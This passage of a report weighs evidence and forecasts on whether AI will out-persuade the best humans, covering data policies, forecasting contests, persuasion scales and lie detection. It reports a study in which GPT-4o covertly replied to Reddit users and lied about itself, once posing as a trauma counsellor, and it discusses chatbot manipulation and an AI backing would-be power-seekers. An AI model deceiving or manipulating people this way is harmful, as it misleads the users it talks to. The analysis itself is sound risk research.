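Companies can't train on every conversation people have with their models. According to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on Temporary Chats, and it trains on data from business customers and companies that connect their own software to its models only if they opt in. A later version of the policy adds that when someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

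In August 2025, Anthropic started asking individual users for permission to train on their conversations. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it will keep new conversations for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. It won't train on conversations the user deletes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on commercial customers' data by default, unless someone submits a rating or otherwise agrees. It then stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Organisations can switch the rating button off.

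With so many users, these rules still leave a great deal of data, so they affect its quality more than its quantity. People who refuse permission may be more wary of being influenced than people who agree, so a model could learn tactics that work best on trusting people. Ratings may add to this bias, because rating an answer can bring in a conversation that the company would otherwise have left out, and people who rate answers are probably not typical users.

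Some privacy protections also make it hard to find out whether an effect lasted. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before using it, and doesn't combine the rating with the person's other conversations, so it can't use the rated conversation to trace how that person's views changed over the following months. A conversation that the company keeps for only 30 days will be deleted long before a survey like the one Hackenburg and colleagues ran five to ten months later.

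Asking users for their political opinions would also create a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as sensitive personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances, such as with a person's explicit consent. A company could recruit volunteers who consent, as academic researchers do, but would then have thousands of participants instead of a billion.

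In commercial persuasion, the main obstacle to learning from users is that the business that sees the results is separate from the company that trains the model. A retailer or debt collector that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a business service knows which customers paid, but the developers don't train on those conversations by default. The business can still use its results to choose better instructions or to train a reward model that picks among replies. In the 2025 experiments, better instructions helped commercial models more than a reward model did, and a business can change its instructions without the developer's help.

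## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Some forecasters expect AI persuasion to level off near the ability of the best human persuaders, while others expect it to go well beyond that. Their judgement is useful evidence because they may have weighed considerations that no experiment has tested. But we can score a forecast only if its wording makes clear what would count against it, and few forecasts about persuasion are worded that clearly.

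### The prediction that people are near the limit

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI easily beats people at chess, where slow human calculation is a serious handicap, but think few real-world tasks are like this. They argue that in many others, much of the error comes from unavoidable chance, and people already do nearly as well as is possible.

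"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The argument depends on how close people already are to the limit of persuasion, which the essay does not measure. Suppose that even an ideal salesperson could sell a worthless warranty to only 12 shoppers in 100, because the rest have no money to spare or never buy warranties. If trained salespeople already persuade 11, an AI can do only slightly better, however capable it is. If they persuade 5, it could do more than twice as well.

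Narayanan and Kapoor stress the condition about self-interest. They criticise an earlier evaluation in which models tried to change people's stated beliefs or get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People lose nothing by stating a belief, and many give to charity without any pressure. They argue that success on such tests doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

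Three of the contests described earlier come closest to their wording, two by Hackenburg and colleagues and one by Schoenegger and colleagues.

| Contest | Trained human persuaders? | Did listeners have to act? | Was agreeing against their interest? | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy conversations, against elite debaters | Yes | No | No | 4.6 points |
| Charity appeal, against professional canvassers | Yes | Yes | It cost them up to £1, for a cause they may have valued | 14.7 pence |
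| Quiz, when arguing for wrong answers | No | Yes, by choosing an answer | Yes, it could cost them a bonus | 10.3 percentage points |

AI won all three, but none of them meets every condition. The quiz is the best test of self-interest, although those who followed bad advice thought they were helping themselves. The essay doesn't say whether deceiving people in this way counts. It probably should count, since the victim of an investment fraud also believes she is making a good investment. In that case, the quiz fell short because it lacked a skilled opponent, such as an experienced salesperson.

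Linch (2026), who is worried about AI persuasion, shares part of the objection to the charity result. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch argues that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations.

The prediction still stands, mainly because nobody has tested it, but the reasoning behind it has held up less well. It assumed that people are near the limit of what a conversation can do, yet AI moved opinions over 50% more than world-class debaters did.

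Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI won by writing faster. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far their prediction should allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. With an allowance for speed and length, AI only tied with coached debaters, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A person with an AI drafting tool might also catch up with the unlimited AI. But the allowance matters less to how an AI system could affect its listeners, who respond to a message however quickly it was written.

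Researchers could test the prediction directly by giving each volunteer £50 and having either an AI or an experienced salesperson try to sell them a lottery ticket that costs £50 and pays out £30 on average. Afterwards, they would refund anyone who lost money, so no one would end up worse off. If the salespeople succeeded with 40% of volunteers and the AI with 50%, the researchers would need about 390 volunteers per group to detect the difference reliably.

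Some critics reply that AI has already led people to harm themselves, and point to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to a chatbot, as clear evidence that existing systems can manipulate people. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* doubts this, partly because such cases seem relatively rare. These cases are serious, but they don't show what the same people would have done without a chatbot, or whether another person could have influenced them as much. A chatbot with about a billion users could also be linked to many tragedies even if it had little influence on the average user.

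### The parallel prediction about world events

The prediction about forecasting is easier to score, because an election has a clear result. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

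| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. The interval is wide, but it excludes a lead like the one the professionals had in 2025. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals did better than every bot.

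Other results are slightly better for AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports the first AI win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how well superforecasters would do on newer questions.

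Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that finding. The company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, says language models have not matched its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close.

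The prediction, as worded, has held so far, because a tie is not meaningful outperformance. But we would also see a tie if AI were about to overtake people. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. This slowdown could be the start of a plateau, but the summer score is so uncertain that it could also be noise.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander treats forecasting as a test case for persuasion. He argues that if AI reaches the top human level at forecasting and stops, people may be near the limit at persuasion too. If it keeps improving, we should worry that persuasion will follow. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

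In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at forecasting. The opposing argument relies on a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on box-office revenue. He replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable. On football, the markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast. On Metaculus questions, professional forecasters beat that constant forecast by 0.13.

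Alexander also estimates how large AI's advantage could become, by analogy with chess and with past improvements in forecasting. If a market of skilled people gives an event a 50% chance and it then happens, he calculates that the best possible AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the analogy. These estimates are rough. Two people could also agree that AI will estimate 56% where experts estimate 50%, but disagree about whether that is "meaningfully" better and so refutes Narayanan and Kapoor.

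*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that Alexander extrapolates too readily and overstates how much a limit on forecasting would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. The second objection is right for persuasion. The limit on forecasting depends on how unpredictable events are, while the limit on persuasion depends on how listeners respond, so AI could be close to one limit and far from the other.

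Forecasting also provides much better feedback than persuasion. Each question has a closing date and an answer that anyone can check, and a developer can score a system on thousands of questions. If AI outperforms the best forecasters, that will show what it can do with plentiful, accurate feedback, which persuasion usually lacks.

In both skills, speed can help a lot even without greater accuracy. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander attributes this to the AI's ability to look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each. The founder doubted that he could do it again, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and rivals were arriving. A persuader that relies on volume could also become less effective as listeners learn its tactics.

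### Time with the listener, and which skill comes first

One argument from 2021 is that persuasion is limited less by skill than by time. A partner or close friend probably influences someone's views more than any advertisement does, because they spend so many hours together. No campaign can give each voter that much attention, but an AI companion or assistant could. On this view, AI might have a large effect on people's opinions without being better at arguing than a person.

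The argument came with two milestones. AI reaches the higher one when a person who talks to it for as long as they like, knowing it might lie, has about an even chance of trusting it above their other sources of information for the next few days. It reaches the lower one when a person who uses an AI companion for some months has about an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it, after which it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. According to the argument, AI could reach these milestones within five to ten years, or between 2026 and 2031.

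The large persuasion experiments have not tested either milestone, though researchers could test both. The closest evidence is the eight-week experiment in which a covertly persuasive chatbot had almost no effect. This is evidence against the idea that months of ordinary use are enough to make a chatbot persuasive. It is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because people who asked a chatbot for help with everyday tasks may not have formed a bond with it. The 2021 argument also depends on developers being able to easily get large amounts of feedback on both engagement and persuasion. Deployed chatbots provide plenty of feedback on engagement but little on persuasion.

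In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. On a narrow reading he was right, because AI already beats expert persuaders in short text conversations and has not surpassed people at everything. If superhuman persuasion means outdoing the best politicians and diplomats at their own work, it hasn't happened.

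A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed at a different order, with AI becoming superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion. The commenter reasoned that evolution has shaped people to persuade one another but not to prove theorems, so human persuaders should be harder to beat. Mathematics also has better feedback, because a computer can check a proof. The guess looks good now that AI is solving important open problems in mathematics, though the commenter had doubts because language models were already fairly persuasive.

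In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI is reasonably likely to far surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. But after recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks this is somewhat less likely to happen before AI can do that research entirely on its own. The 2023 forecast based on a million parallel conversations concerns 2030, so it is too early to score.

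### What exceptional persuaders show

People who expect AI to surpass every human persuader often start from the best persuaders in history. They argue that an AI could learn to imitate each of them and would exceed any one of them by combining their strengths. It could also have advantages no person has, such as a vast store of knowledge, perfect self-control and time to rehearse each reply on a simulated listener. Supporters add that the most extreme case anyone has seen is rarely the true limit. Someone who had only ever lived in Athens, for example, would underestimate how cold weather can get.

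Sceptics answer that famous persuaders may owe some of their success to circumstances. Most politicians who rose from nowhere did it once, in one country, and we rarely see anyone repeat it somewhere quite different. Rasputin had great influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but the Tsarina was isolated at court and both believed he could heal their sick son. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. If the sceptics are right, copying a great persuader's manner would recover only part of the success.

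The contests between AI and people give the sceptics some support. Persuaders within each group had similar skill, which leaves little room for exceptional persuaders, at least in short text conversations with strangers. Combining the best model, instruction, training and tailoring helped in the 2025 experiments, but the gain doesn't suggest that advantages multiply without limit. Some strengths also conflict, since warm negotiating agents reached more deals but took less of the value.

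*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that luck matters but argues that an AI could overcome it by persistence. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who make progress. If each had an independent 1% chance of taking power, backing 100 would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The chances would not be independent, though, because a few exposed attempts would put everyone else on guard. And if the plan did work, much of its success would be due to the number of attempts rather than to skill in any one conversation.

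It helps to be specific about how much persuasion someone is predicting. One scale proposed on the forum LessWrong has five levels:

| Level | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at a local car dealer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give people entirely new goals |
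| 4. Hypnotic | Have a much stronger effect than any person, either by tailoring a leader's charisma to huge numbers of people or by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Total control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of |

The scale's creator would be surprised if AI could go beyond the first version of level 4, and doubts that tailoring to each individual would work much better than dividing people into about 100 types. The small gain from tailoring in the 2025 experiments is consistent with that doubt. Nearly all the tests so far concern skills at level 2, where AI is ahead on some tasks. They provide little evidence about level 3, because a 14-minute conversation about British policy doesn't test whether AI can lead someone to adopt a new purpose in life.

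### Thresholds and dates

In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, made persuasion one of four risk categories. A model would have reached the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor later predicted that AI would not surpass trained people at a similar ability.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address the risk in other ways, including by investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning. These measures can limit how customers use a model, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold the model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its own framework in September 2025.

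Any such threshold depends heavily on the test. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o on the kind of arguments people post on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum. When OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of written arguments, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly let it reply to real users, its accounts did better than about 98% of people at changing minds. The AI lied about itself in some replies, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because someone using AI to do harm would let it lie too. The two tests also measured different things, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from lying.

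Predictions with dates are scarce, partly because people disagree about what they are predicting. A forecaster who writes only that "superhuman persuasion" will arrive by 2028 may never have to admit a mistake. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that the term is so loose that contrived studies are probably meaningless as measures of it. That is too pessimistic, because we can still learn about effects on donations or votes by testing them, whatever we call the skill.

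Linch avoids some of this vagueness by placing AI on a scale of human ability. Linch's estimate puts AI between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, but only between the average person and the average professional in the real world. The real-world rating is lower partly because people in sales and similar jobs seem to have adopted AI no faster than other office workers, whereas programmers adopted it very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take years to change how they work even when the technology is ready. This could also explain the slow adoption, which is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive the models are.

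Forecasts of what AI can do may be more reliable than forecasts of what it will do to society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews well-known predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the years to 2026. The technical predictions, such as language models becoming chatbots and then agents, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. So a forecast that AI will win a persuasion contest deserves more confidence than one that it will swing an election.

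### The missing forecasts about lie detection

Forecasters have written far less about AI lie detection than about AI persuasion. The closest thing to a prediction comes from Loconte and colleagues, who argue that programs judging people's statements can't exceed 70% to 75% accuracy, but they don't say how long they expect that limit to hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their reasoning to lie detection, but half of it fits. A detector that only reads statements probably faces a lot of error that nobody can remove, because cues to lying are weak and inconsistent. But people are not near the limit, since trained programs and expert interviewers both do much better than most people. If AI can outperform people because they are far below the limit, it should do so more easily in lie detection than in persuasion, provided that developers can find out who was lying.

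To be useful, a forecast such as "AI will detect lies with 90% accuracy by 2030" would need to include separate figures for lies and truths, on speakers and situations new to the system. It would also need to specify whether the system could ask questions and check records, because a forecaster could reasonably expect 90% with those advantages and much less without them.
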